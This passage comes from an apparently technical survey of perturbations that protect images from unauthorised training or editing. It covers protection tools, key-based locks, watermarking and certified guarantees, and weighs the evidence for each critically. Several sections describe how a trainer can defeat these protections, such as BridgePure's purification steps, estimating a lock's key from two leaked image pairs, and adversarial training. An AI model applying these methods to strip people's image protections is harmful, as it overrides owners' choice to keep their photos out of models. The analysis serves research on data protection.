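A user can also alter an image without training on it, by giving it to an already trained generator with a prompt. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, found that protection can make the result follow the prompt more closely.

They used PhotoGuard, a tool designed to prevent such edits, on Flickr8k, a collection of about 8,000 captioned photos. For each photo they wrote one prompt close to the original caption and one far from it. For a photo of a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin, the close prompt might ask for a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house, and the far one for two cats on a couch. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then edited the clean and protected versions of each photo, and two automatic scores measured how well each result matched the prompt.

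The table shows how often the edit of the protected version matched the prompt at least as well as the edit of the clean version. The last three rows come from a second experiment, in which the prompt specified a different artistic style.

| Tool and task | First score (CLIP-S) | Second score (PAC-S++) |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, close prompt | 54.23% | 61.82% |
| PhotoGuard, far prompt | 61.54% | 67.79% |
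| PhotoGuard, photo in a new style | 77.54% | 68.43% |
| Mist, artwork in a new style | 54.15% | 56.90% |
| Glaze, artwork in a new style | 54.12% | 56.90% |

Tang and colleagues attribute this to how a diffusion model edits images. The model replaces noisy areas with new content that fits the prompt and leaves cleaner areas mostly unchanged. A perturbation adds noise, so the model may replace more of the picture.

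The results are good evidence that PhotoGuard often fails to ruin an edit, but weaker evidence that it makes a picture easier to exploit. A model that ignored the owner's photo and drew two cats on a couch would still score well on the far prompt. For Mist and Glaze, the figures are also only a little above 50%.

Glaze is meant to stop a model from learning a painter's own style. The Glaze experiment tested a different threat, using an already trained model to give a painting a new, unrelated style. The fine-tuning tests by Hönig and colleagues are better evidence of whether Glaze stops imitation.

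## Protecting part of the data while authorised training still works

Some owners want to block some training on their images but allow the rest. A photographer may want only paying clients to be able to train on their pictures, and someone who wants to stay out of a face-recognition system may not want to damage it for others. But a perturbation has the same effect on everyone who trains on the released images. To let the training they want succeed, owners can protect only some of the images or give authorised trainers a way around the protection. Owners who would settle for evidence of misuse can instead mark the images without harming training.

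### Mixing protected and clean images

In most of the experiments so far, the trainer had access only to protected images. A real trainer may have copied some images before the owner began protecting them, or may have other sources of clean images. Fowl and colleagues therefore trained networks on mixtures of clean and TAP-protected photos, and compared the results with training on the clean photos alone. The figures are clean accuracies in per cent.

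| Share of clean photos | CIFAR-10, clean photos only | CIFAR-10, protected photos added | ImageNet, clean photos only | ImageNet, protected photos added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30 | 85.34 | 45.18 | 47.81 |
| 20% | 87.90 | 88.23 | 53.48 | 54.24 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 | 62.79 | 61.20 |
| 80% | 93.90 | 93.65 | 64.65 | 63.95 |

On CIFAR-10, adding 45,000 protected photos to 5,000 clean ones raised accuracy by three points. Judging by the next row, about 2,700 more clean photos would have done the same. Once half of the photos are clean, the protected ones slightly lower accuracy. With TAP, the trainer therefore still loses most of the benefit of the protected photos, but the model is no longer ruined, since making a tenth of the data clean raises accuracy from below 10% to 85%.

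The earlier example with dogs and ships shows how this can happen. A clean dog $c$ and a protected dog $u$ have the same visible feature, but their faint signals have opposite signs, so the signals cancel when the model learns equally from both:

$$c+u=(1,\ 0,\ \ldots,\ 0)$$

With weights proportional to this sum, the model uses only the visible feature and classifies both kinds of image correctly. Training moves towards such weights even if clean images are rare. Clean images produce large gradients as long as the model misclassifies them, while the gradients from protected images shrink once the model fits them. The optimisation then converges to a useful solution.

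So a trainer who also has some clean photos risks little by scraping protected ones. The protection may satisfy an owner who wants to contribute nothing to the model, but it won't deter scraping.

### Protecting one person or class

Protecting every photo of one class has a very different result from protecting a random share of all classes. In face recognition, each person is a class. In the test mentioned earlier, Fowl and colleagues computed class-targeted perturbations on an existing face-recognition network, and accuracy on the protected people fell from 86% to 8%.

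This kind of protection can stop a model from learning the protected classes with little effect on the others. *Learnability Lock* (Peng and Chen, 2022) protected four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes using a method described below. A ResNet-50 trained on this data misclassified nearly all clean photos from those four classes, but its results on the other six hardly changed.

The model fails on the protected classes because the trainer has no clean examples of them. This condition is hard for a private person to meet, because friends may have posted clean photos of the same face. Results from training on mixtures of clean and protected images suggest that a modest share of clean photos could undo much of the protection.

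### Perturbations designed for mixtures

Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, tried to make protected photos harmful even when the trainer mixes them with clean ones. They think that the usual two-level problem works badly here because its levels conflict. The trainer lowers the loss on clean photos, while the owner tries to raise the loss on photos from the same source. Their method, parameter matching, gives the owner a different target:

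1. Set aside some clean photos as a stand-in for those the trainer will get elsewhere.
2. Train a deliberately bad model on these photos together with the owner's photos, giving the owner's photos random wrong labels.
3. Alongside it, train a second model on the same mixture, but with correct labels and the current perturbations on the owner's photos.
4. After each update, adjust the perturbations to bring the second model's parameters closer to those of the bad one.

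The table shows the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Training on clean photos alone gave 94.1%.

| Protection | 40% protected | 60% protected | 80% protected | All protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 91.9 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 19.2 |
| TAP | 91.9 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 8.2 |
| Parameter matching | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 19.4 |

With 80% of the photos protected, parameter matching substantially reduced accuracy. Training on only the unprotected 20% would probably have given close to the 87.90% accuracy that Fowl and colleagues measured, so the trainer would have done much better to discard the protected photos.

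The perturbations in the table are more visible than usual because they all had a budget of 25/255, about three times the usual 8/255. At 8/255, the model still reached 90.9% accuracy with 80% of the photos protected. The share of photos protected also matters. With only 20% protected, accuracy was 88.4% even at the larger budget.

A trainer who collects photos from several sources can also find the protected source by training a separate model on each one. The model trained only on the protected photos does badly on clean test photos, and Yu and Sakuma used this to identify the protected source every time. They argue that the owner still benefits, because the trainer has to do extra work and then throws the photos away. This is true if the owner only wants to keep the photos out of the model.

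### Locks that a key can open

Peng and Chen wanted authorised clients to be able to restore the photos. Their learnability lock changes each photo with a function that a key holder can reverse. In the linear version, each class $y$ has its own multiplier and offset for every pixel value:

$$x'=w_y\odot x+b_y \qquad\qquad x=(x'-b_y)/w_y$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each pixel value is multiplied separately. The left-hand formula locks the photo and the right-hand one restores it. Suppose a pixel has the value 120, and the key for its class contains a multiplier of 1.01 and an offset of 3. The locked value is 124.2. Subtracting 3 and then dividing by 1.01 gives 120 again. If the same pixel is 200 in another photo of the class, it becomes 205. At a budget of 8/255, the multiplier stays between about 0.984 and 1.016 and the offset between −4 and 4, so no value can change by more than 8.

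The owner finds the multipliers and offsets in much the same way as one generates error-minimising noise, by alternately training a network and adjusting the lock to lower the network's loss. For CIFAR-10, the key has 61,440 numbers, whereas a key to undo a separate perturbation for every photo would need about 154 million.

Peng and Chen also built a lock from a small convolutional network $h_y$ for each class:

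$$x'=x+\varepsilon\tanh\!\big(h_y(x)\big)$$

There is no simple formula for undoing the lock. The key holder takes the locked photo as a first guess at the original, computes the change the lock would make to that guess, subtracts that change from the locked photo to get a new guess, and repeats. Peng and Chen limit how strongly $h_y$ can react to differences in its input, so the guess improves each time, and five rounds are enough.

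Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, use a simpler key, with one perturbation per class. An authorised user looks up each photo's class and subtracts the matching perturbation. On 100 classes of ImageNet, five networks averaged 72.78% accuracy with the original photos, 3.77% with the protected ones and 71.92% with the restored ones. The protection also worked on a commercial training platform whose model and settings the researchers didn't know, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.20% to 16.33%.

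Their explanation is less convincing than these results. They say that the perturbations minimise the mutual information between a network's input and output, which measures how much the output depends on the input. But their formula minimises the network's average uncertainty about its answer for each photo. A network that confidently sorts photos into ten equally common classes has almost no uncertainty about each photo, yet its output depends heavily on the input. In practice, the method makes the network very confident about protected photos, which is close to what error-minimising noise does.

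### Images that only one network can learn from

Ye and Wang (2024), in *Ungeneralizable Examples*, do without a recovery step. The owner chooses one network in advance, including its architecture and starting parameters, and perturbs the photos so that this network can learn from them and others can't. A second network, the generator, produces the perturbations, and the owner trains it with three objectives:

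- On the chosen network, protected photos should produce nearly the same gradients as clean ones at several points in training. This reverses the gradient alignment in the first 2021 paper by Fowl and colleagues, which steered training in a harmful direction.
- The photos' features should move away from their true class and towards an unrelated one. The owner measures this with CLIP, a large public model trained on captioned images, in the hope that the effect carries over to other networks.
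- Outsiders should not be able to train a network of their own by imitating the chosen network's answers.

The next table compares the three designs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The figures are clean accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Original photos | Unauthorised training | Authorised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability lock, linear | 91.60 | 12.38 | 90.66 |
| Learnability lock, convolutional | 91.02 | 16.60 | 91.95 |
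| Reversible examples, budget 4/255 | 94.49 | 10.50 | 94.43 |
| Ungeneralizable examples | 95.05 | 26.12 | 93.89 |

In the last row, the unauthorised network has the same architecture as the authorised one and differs only in its starting parameters. Unauthorised networks with other architectures reached between 26% and 36% accuracy, or up to 48% when they imitated the authorised network. Adding a second authorised network weakened the protection, raising the accuracy of a simple convolutional network from 26.46% to 43.28%.

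Ye and Wang allow outsiders to have the authorised network but test only whether they can copy its knowledge. Anyone who knows the network's starting parameters could repeat the authorised training, so the owner would have to keep those parameters secret.

### How a lock can fail

The owner could also send authorised clients the original photos over a private channel. This would need no lock, and the public copies could have any perturbation, including TAP. A key mainly saves bandwidth. The key to the linear lock takes up about 250 kilobytes at four bytes per number, while the CIFAR-10 training photos take up about 150 megabytes uncompressed. That saving can be useful with a very large collection, but it requires a perturbation that someone can reverse. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that if a trusted party can undo a reversible face filter, an adversary can try to do the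 same.

A single perturbation per class is the easiest kind to undo. A trainer who has the clean and protected versions of one photo can subtract one from the other to get the key for that class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove class-wise error-minimising noise with their linear model even without such a pair. They cite the learnability lock as a reason for studying class-wise perturbations, but did not test the lock itself.

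Peng and Chen expected their lock to resist this kind of analysis because it changes each photo differently. In the linear version, though, the differences are small. The pixel in the example above changed by 4.2 in one photo and by 5 in the other, so most of the change is common to the whole class, and a linear model might well find it. One leaked pair isn't enough to calculate both the multiplier and the offset, but two pairs from the same class give a close estimate. If the lock rounds values to whole numbers, so that 120 becomes 124 and 200 becomes 205, the trainer would calculate a multiplier of 1.0125 and an offset of 2.5, which are close to the true values. More pairs would improve the estimates. The convolutional lock is much harder to solve this way.

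In their own tests, a key made for one locked copy of CIFAR-10 did not unlock another, and accuracy stayed below 20%. Two of the four accuracy figures also appear in the results of a different experiment, so they may be copying errors. Adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy to 65.53% against the linear lock and 71.78% against the convolutional one, still well below the 86% it reached against TAP and error-minimising noise.

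Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *BridgePure*, show that a trainer can learn to undo a protection without knowing how it works. They assume that the protection is available as a public tool, as Glaze is, and that the trainer has a few clean photos similar to the protected ones. These could be photos the owner published before using the tool, or pictures that other guests took at the same party. The trainer then proceeds as follows:

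1. Run the clean photos through the tool to get pairs of clean and protected versions.
2. Train a diffusion bridge model on the pairs. It starts from the protected photo instead of random noise and changes it step by step into the clean one.
3. Apply the model to all the other protected photos and train on the results.

With very few pairs, the bridge model may memorise them instead of learning the general change. To prevent this, the trainer first adds random noise to the protected photos. The method doesn't need a large pre-trained diffusion model, unlike the purification methods tested earlier. The researchers tried it against nine protections, including TAP, and report that it can restore accuracy to its level before protection.

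If locking requires a secret key, outsiders have no public tool for making pairs of clean and locked images, so they would have to get them elsewhere. An authorised client could pass some on, and outsiders could also pair a locked photo with an old copy from before the owner locked it.

### Marking images for later proof

An owner can also accept that training will succeed and mark their images to try to prove afterwards that they were used. Zhang and colleagues describe such marks as "evidence rather than sabotage".

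Reversible unlearnable examples contain a hidden 64-bit watermark as well as the perturbation. The watermark remains after an authorised user removes the perturbation, so the owner can still identify the restored photos if that user leaks them. On ImageNet photos, fewer than 0.3% of the watermark's bits were read incorrectly, with or without the perturbation. Perturbed photos needed a separate decoder, because adding a perturbation to an existing watermark had raised the error rate from 0.39% to as much as 7.51%. The watermark also seems to account for the small loss of accuracy after recovery. Because the owner reads the watermark from the photo itself, it can't show whether somebody trained a model on that photo.

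Radioactive data, a method that Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts a mark in the images that carries over to the trained model:

1. The owner takes a trained network and uses its last layer of features, which for a ResNet-18 is a list of 512 numbers per photo.
2. For each class, the owner chooses a random direction $u$ among all possible directions in these 512 dimensions and keeps it secret.
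3. The owner perturbs the photos slightly so that their features move in the direction for their class, and keeps the correct labels.
4. A network trained on the photos learns a list of weights $w$ for each class. Since the mark helps to predict the class, these weights tilt towards $u$.

To test a suspect model, the owner first matches its features to those of the original network, using ordinary photos, and then calculates the cosine between $u$ and $w$ for each class. If the model never saw the marked photos, $u$ is just a random direction, and the cosine should be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{512}=0.044$. A cosine of 0.1 or more would then occur by chance with a probability $p$ of about 1.2%. This is weak evidence for one class, but the owner can combine the classes:

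$$S=-2\sum_{k=1}^{10}\ln p_k$$

Without a mark, $S$ follows a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom. If the cosine is 0.1 in all ten classes, $S$ is about 89, and the probability of a value this high by chance is around one in ten billion.

On ImageNet, Sablayrolles and colleagues detected the mark ($p < 0.0001$) when only 1% of the training photos had it, and the mark had almost no effect on accuracy. It acts as a very weak shortcut that influences the model without replacing what it learns from the pictures. The test needs access to the model's parameters, which a private trainer is unlikely to provide. A less sensitive version needs only the model's outputs, and compares the model's loss on marked and unmarked copies of the same photos. A trainer might weaken the mark with purification.

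### Choosing between the approaches

Without a secret, only protecting a whole person or class can block unwanted training and leave other training on the same public collection intact. This doesn't let a chosen partner learn the protected class, because the partner would need something other trainers lack, either the original photos, a key or a set of starting parameters. All the approaches in the table work only if the trainer doesn't use an effective countermeasure.

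| Approach | Effect on unwanted training | Main cost to the owner | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP on a random share of the photos | The protected photos add little, but the model works | Computing time | The trainer can't easily replace the photos |
| TAP on all photos of a person or class | The model fails on that person or class | Computing time | The trainer has no clean photos of them |
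| Parameter matching | The whole model gets worse | Visible changes | The owner supplies at least 40% of the data, and the trainer doesn't test each source |
| Lock or reversible perturbation | The model fails without the key | Distributing and guarding the key | Nobody leaks the key or enough pairs |
| Ungeneralizable examples | Other networks learn much less | One to four points of authorised accuracy | The starting parameters stay secret |
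| Radioactive data | None, but the owner may be able to prove it | Almost none in accuracy | The owner can examine or query the model |

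## Deciding what can be guaranteed

An owner whose photos have passed every published test knows only that certain trainers failed. If a ResNet-18 trained on protected photos reaches 10% accuracy on clean ones, one architecture did badly with one training routine, and another trainer may do better. The owner needs an upper limit on the clean accuracy any trainer can reach, but each test provides only a lower limit. The unlearnable distance doesn't help, because it also describes individual training runs. In their survey of protective perturbations, Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have tested most of them mainly against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all.

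Anyone who offers a guarantee has to specify which trainers it covers, what models they may end up with, how accurate those models can be on clean images, and how likely the limit is to hold. It can't cover everyone, since a trainer could ignore the protected photos and use clean ones from elsewhere. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, define the true learnability of a protected dataset as

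$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta} A(\theta)$$

where $A(\theta)$ is the clean accuracy of a network with parameters θ, and Θ contains all the parameters a trainer could end up with. If Θ contains every possible ResNet-18, it includes the one that somebody trained on clean CIFAR-10 photos. The maximum is then at least about 95%, whatever the owner does to the photos. An owner can therefore only promise something about a smaller set, and the promise is worth little if real trainers end up outside it.

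### A limit from random noise

Wang and colleagues chose networks close to one that the owner has trained. They calculate their limit, certified learnability, as follows:

1. Train a network on the protected photos.
2. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to each of its parameters, and measure the clean accuracy of the resulting network.
3. Repeat step 2 with fresh noise until there are 1,000 results, and sort them.
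4. Read off the accuracy at a high percentile $\bar q$, with a small allowance for the limited number of samples.

The percentile comes from the formula

$$\bar q=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, $q$ is the probability with which the limit should hold, and η is how far the centre of the noise may move from the owner's network. If the centre moves a short way, the old and new noise distributions overlap heavily, so the share of networks below a given accuracy can't change much. With $q=0.9$, $\sigma=0.25$ and $\eta=0.3$, the percentile is 99.3. If 99.3% of the noisy networks around the original centre have accuracy below 14%, at least 90% of those around any centre within 0.3 of it do too.

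The limit therefore applies to networks drawn at random near the owner's, and one draw in ten may exceed it. It doesn't constrain the training loss, so a trainer's optimisation may converge completely.

Wang and colleagues also designed perturbations for this purpose, called provably unlearnable examples (PUE). They are error-minimising noise with one pattern per class, but the owner adds random noise to the crafting network's parameters, so each pattern has to work on many slightly different networks. Crafting the patterns for CIFAR-10 took about 40 hours on a graphics processor. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on PUE photos.

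| Network or training method | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Certified limit for random draws, depending on η and σ | 10.8 to 14.4 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 10.62 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 10.00 |
| DenseNet-121, ordinary training | 10.31 |
| Blending pairs of photos | 24.66 |
| Automatically chosen augmentation | 35.33 |
| Fine-tuning on a fifth of the clean training photos | 72.37 |
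| Adversarial training, radius 8/255 | 85.03 |

The published limits range from 10.1% to 13.7%, but Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.68 percentage points from them to make methods easier to compare. The table gives the unadjusted limits because those are the ones an owner would have to promise.

### Who is outside the certified set

Adversarial training on clean photos gave 84.97%, so PUE doesn't reduce accuracy for a trainer who uses adversarial training. The certificate also excludes trainers who purify the photos, add clean ones or start from a pre-trained network, unless their parameters end up similar to the random draws. A limit for a ResNet-18 doesn't apply to a ResNet-50, because the two have different numbers of parameters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most real trainers may fall outside the set, and present their certificate as a first step.

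The guarantee may not cover even ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, the highest certified limit on accuracy was below 1.7%, but a ResNet-18 trained in the usual way reached 2.62%, which is still very poor.

Wang and colleagues argue that the set does include ordinary training runs. They trained ten ResNet-18s on PUE photos and found that corresponding parameters typically differed by about 0.01, far less than the noise of 0.25. But a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so noise of 0.25 in each moves the network a total distance of about 830, while two of the trained networks are only about 33 apart. A random draw will practically never land that close to a trained network, so every trained network could do well even if 90% of draws do badly.

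Gradient descent can also find good networks that random noise misses. In the fine-tuning experiment, most of the accuracy returned within a distance of 1 from the network trained on protected photos. This shows that a useful network can lie very close to a useless one, although training from scratch on the same share of clean photos would work better than fine-tuning.

Two perturbations can have similar certified limits even when fine-tuning recovers far more accuracy with one than with the other. At a radius of 1, the unadjusted limits were 13.7% for ordinary error-minimising noise and 14.4% for PUE. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the owner's network within a distance of 2, accuracy rose to nearly 60% with the ordinary noise and only to 12.98% with PUE. Most of PUE's advantage came from the special way the owner had trained the PUE network. For networks trained normally, fine-tuning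 reached 78.55% with the ordinary noise and 72.37% with PUE.

*UTOPIA* (2026) derives a later certificate for tabular data rather than images. It assumes that the useful information and the added shortcut occupy separate, perpendicular parts of the data. TAP wouldn't satisfy this assumption because it reverses faint features that clean images also contain.

### Making the photos ambiguous

A guarantee could cover every trainer if the photos themselves were so ambiguous that no classifier could sort them. The usual measure of ambiguity is the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could reach on a distribution:

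$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[1-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)\Big]$$

Here $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that an image $x$ has the label $c$. The best possible classifier always picks the most probable label, and its mistakes are unavoidable.

Suppose a collection has 40 clear photos of dogs, 40 clear photos of ships and 20 photos so blurred that they look identical. Of the blurred photos, 12 show dogs and 8 show ships. The best rule is to call every blurred photo a dog, which gives 8 mistakes in 100, so the Bayes error is 8%. If the owner then alters 10 clear photos of dogs and 10 of ships to look exactly like the blurred ones, there are 40 identical photos, 22 of dogs and 18 of ships, and the Bayes error rises to 18%.

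No trainer can get below 18% error on the protected photos. But the best rule is still to label clear dogs and clear ships correctly and call blurred photos dogs, and the trainer still learns it. On the clean photos this rule makes 8 mistakes, the fewest possible. The owner has therefore more than doubled the Bayes error without making the trainer's model any worse.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to raise the Bayes error of real photos within a budget of 8/255. Real photos are hardly ever identical, so they estimate the probabilities from similar ones:

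$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\;y_j=c}s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_j,x_i)}$$

The function $s$ is large for similar photos and close to zero for different ones. If the photos near a dog photo, weighted by similarity, are 70% dogs and 30% ships, that dog photo contributes 0.3 to the estimated error. On two overlapping normal distributions with a true Bayes error of 0.1427, the estimate was 0.1426.

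The owner then uses PGD to change all the photos in ways that raise the average. For colour photos, Zhang and colleagues compare ResNet-18 features instead of pixels. The estimate for CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

### What the theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error of the protected images doesn't fall below its starting value. The proof has a gap because it requires a smooth function, and the estimate has a corner wherever the most probable class changes. More importantly, the theorem doesn't bound the error on clean images. The Bayes error of the protected images limits a model's performance only on that distribution, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the performance of a trainer's model.

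Clean accuracy can also fall sharply without any increase in the Bayes error. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) analyses a problem much like the earlier example with dogs and ships, but with random variation within each class. One strong feature has an average value of 1 and many faint ones have an average of 0.01, all with a standard deviation of 1. With 20,000 faint features, the Bayes error is 4.2%. It stays at 4.2% if the owner reverses all the faint features, because the two classes are exactly as far apart as before. But the best classifier for the protected data misclassifies 71.8% of the clean data.

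A high Bayes error wouldn't necessarily stop the optimisation from converging either, because a large network can memorise the labels of ambiguous photos as long as no two are identical.

### Whether 74.5% is unusable

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are more informative than the theorem. Ordinary training on their protected CIFAR-10 photos gave 28.12% accuracy on clean photos, which is weaker protection than many earlier methods provide. More surprisingly, adding the protected half of the dataset to the clean half reduced accuracy from 91.16% to 69.68%. Parameter matching had almost no effect at this budget. If other groups can reproduce the result, owners would have a way to make their scraped photos lower a model's accuracy, though a trainer could still discard them.

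Adversarial training on protected photos reached 74.5% accuracy on clean photos. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting model "largely unusable in practice" and put its accuracy 21.5% below training on the original photos, though the 95.12% they give elsewhere for the original photos would make the gap 20.6 points. Both figures compare adversarial training on protected photos with ordinary training on clean ones. Adversarial training on clean photos also lowers accuracy, to between 85% and 87% in other tests at a radius of 8/255, so the perturbation itself probably accounts for only 10 to 13 points of the gap.

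The claim is too strong. A model that is right three times out of four could still help somebody search a large photo collection, though it would be a bad choice for a safety system. Adversarial training recovered 46 of the 67 points that the perturbation removed. Zhang and colleagues tested no other countermeasure, such as compression or purification, so a trainer might exceed 74.5% accuracy.

Adversarial training has a guarantee, but it favours the trainer. Tao and colleagues prove that a model's error on clean data is at most its adversarial error on the protected data, provided the trainer's radius is at least the owner's budget. Suppose a model classifies a protected photo correctly and no change within 8/255 can change the predicted label. The clean original is within that range, so the model must classify it correctly too. If this is true of 60% of the protected photos, clean accuracy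 is at least 60%.

A trainer can therefore get a lower bound on clean accuracy using only held-out protected photos, although a PGD search may miss some harmful changes and overestimate the bound. The owner can try to craft photos that make the bound low, or exceed the perturbation budget so that the bound no longer applies, as the one-pixel shortcut does.

### If people can still recognise the picture

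Invisible perturbations have a limit that doesn't depend on any particular countermeasure. If a person can still see that a protected photo shows a dog, the photo still contains the information needed to label it. Human vision can then classify clean and protected photos by the same rule, so the Bayes error of the protected photos can't be higher than the human error.

This casts doubt on the estimate of 0.2453. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that human annotators label CIFAR-10 photos with 81.9% to 82.8% accuracy. If they do equally well on protected photos, the true Bayes error is at most about 0.18. The perturbations have probably brought the classes closer together in one ResNet-18's features without making the photos equally ambiguous to other observers. Bayes error is hard to estimate even on ordinary photos. *Is the Performance of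 My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) reports that a vision transformer had a lower error rate on CIFAR-10 than the estimated Bayes error, although no classifier can beat the true Bayes error.

Distances between photos support the same conclusion. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that any two CIFAR-10 training photos with different labels differ by at least 54 steps in some colour value. If the owner moves both photos 8 steps towards each other, at least 38 steps remain, so they can't become identical the way the photos did in the example with blurred dogs and ships. The paper also proves that, for classes this far apart, some classifier correctly labels every clean photo and every version within the budget. But Yang and colleagues measured the distances on existing datasets, and unseen photos could be closer together.

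Neither argument shows that a given trainer can find such a classifier, let alone with little computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. The message may contain the enemy's plans in full, but an observer without the key and with limited computing power can't read them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that how much information is usable also depends on the learner's expressiveness and built-in biases. A ResNet-18 that starts from random parameters tends to learn a shortcut rather than the outline of a dog, while a person who has seen thousands of dogs doesn't notice the shortcut.

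Protecting a photo differs from encrypting a message because the photo's owner wants everyone to be able to see what it shows, whereas a well-encrypted message is unreadable to anyone without the key. The owner therefore has to rely on a difference between human vision and the trainer's methods, and nobody has proved that this difference must last.

Because people can still recognise the protected images, no invisible perturbation can keep every possible classifier below human accuracy, but a trainer isn't guaranteed to exceed that level. Networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 photos reach about 95%, well above the annotators, perhaps partly because they use faint patterns that people ignore. An owner might be able to permanently erase some of those patterns without changing what people see. The argument also doesn't establish how much computation, clean data or prior training a trainer would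 need to match human accuracy.
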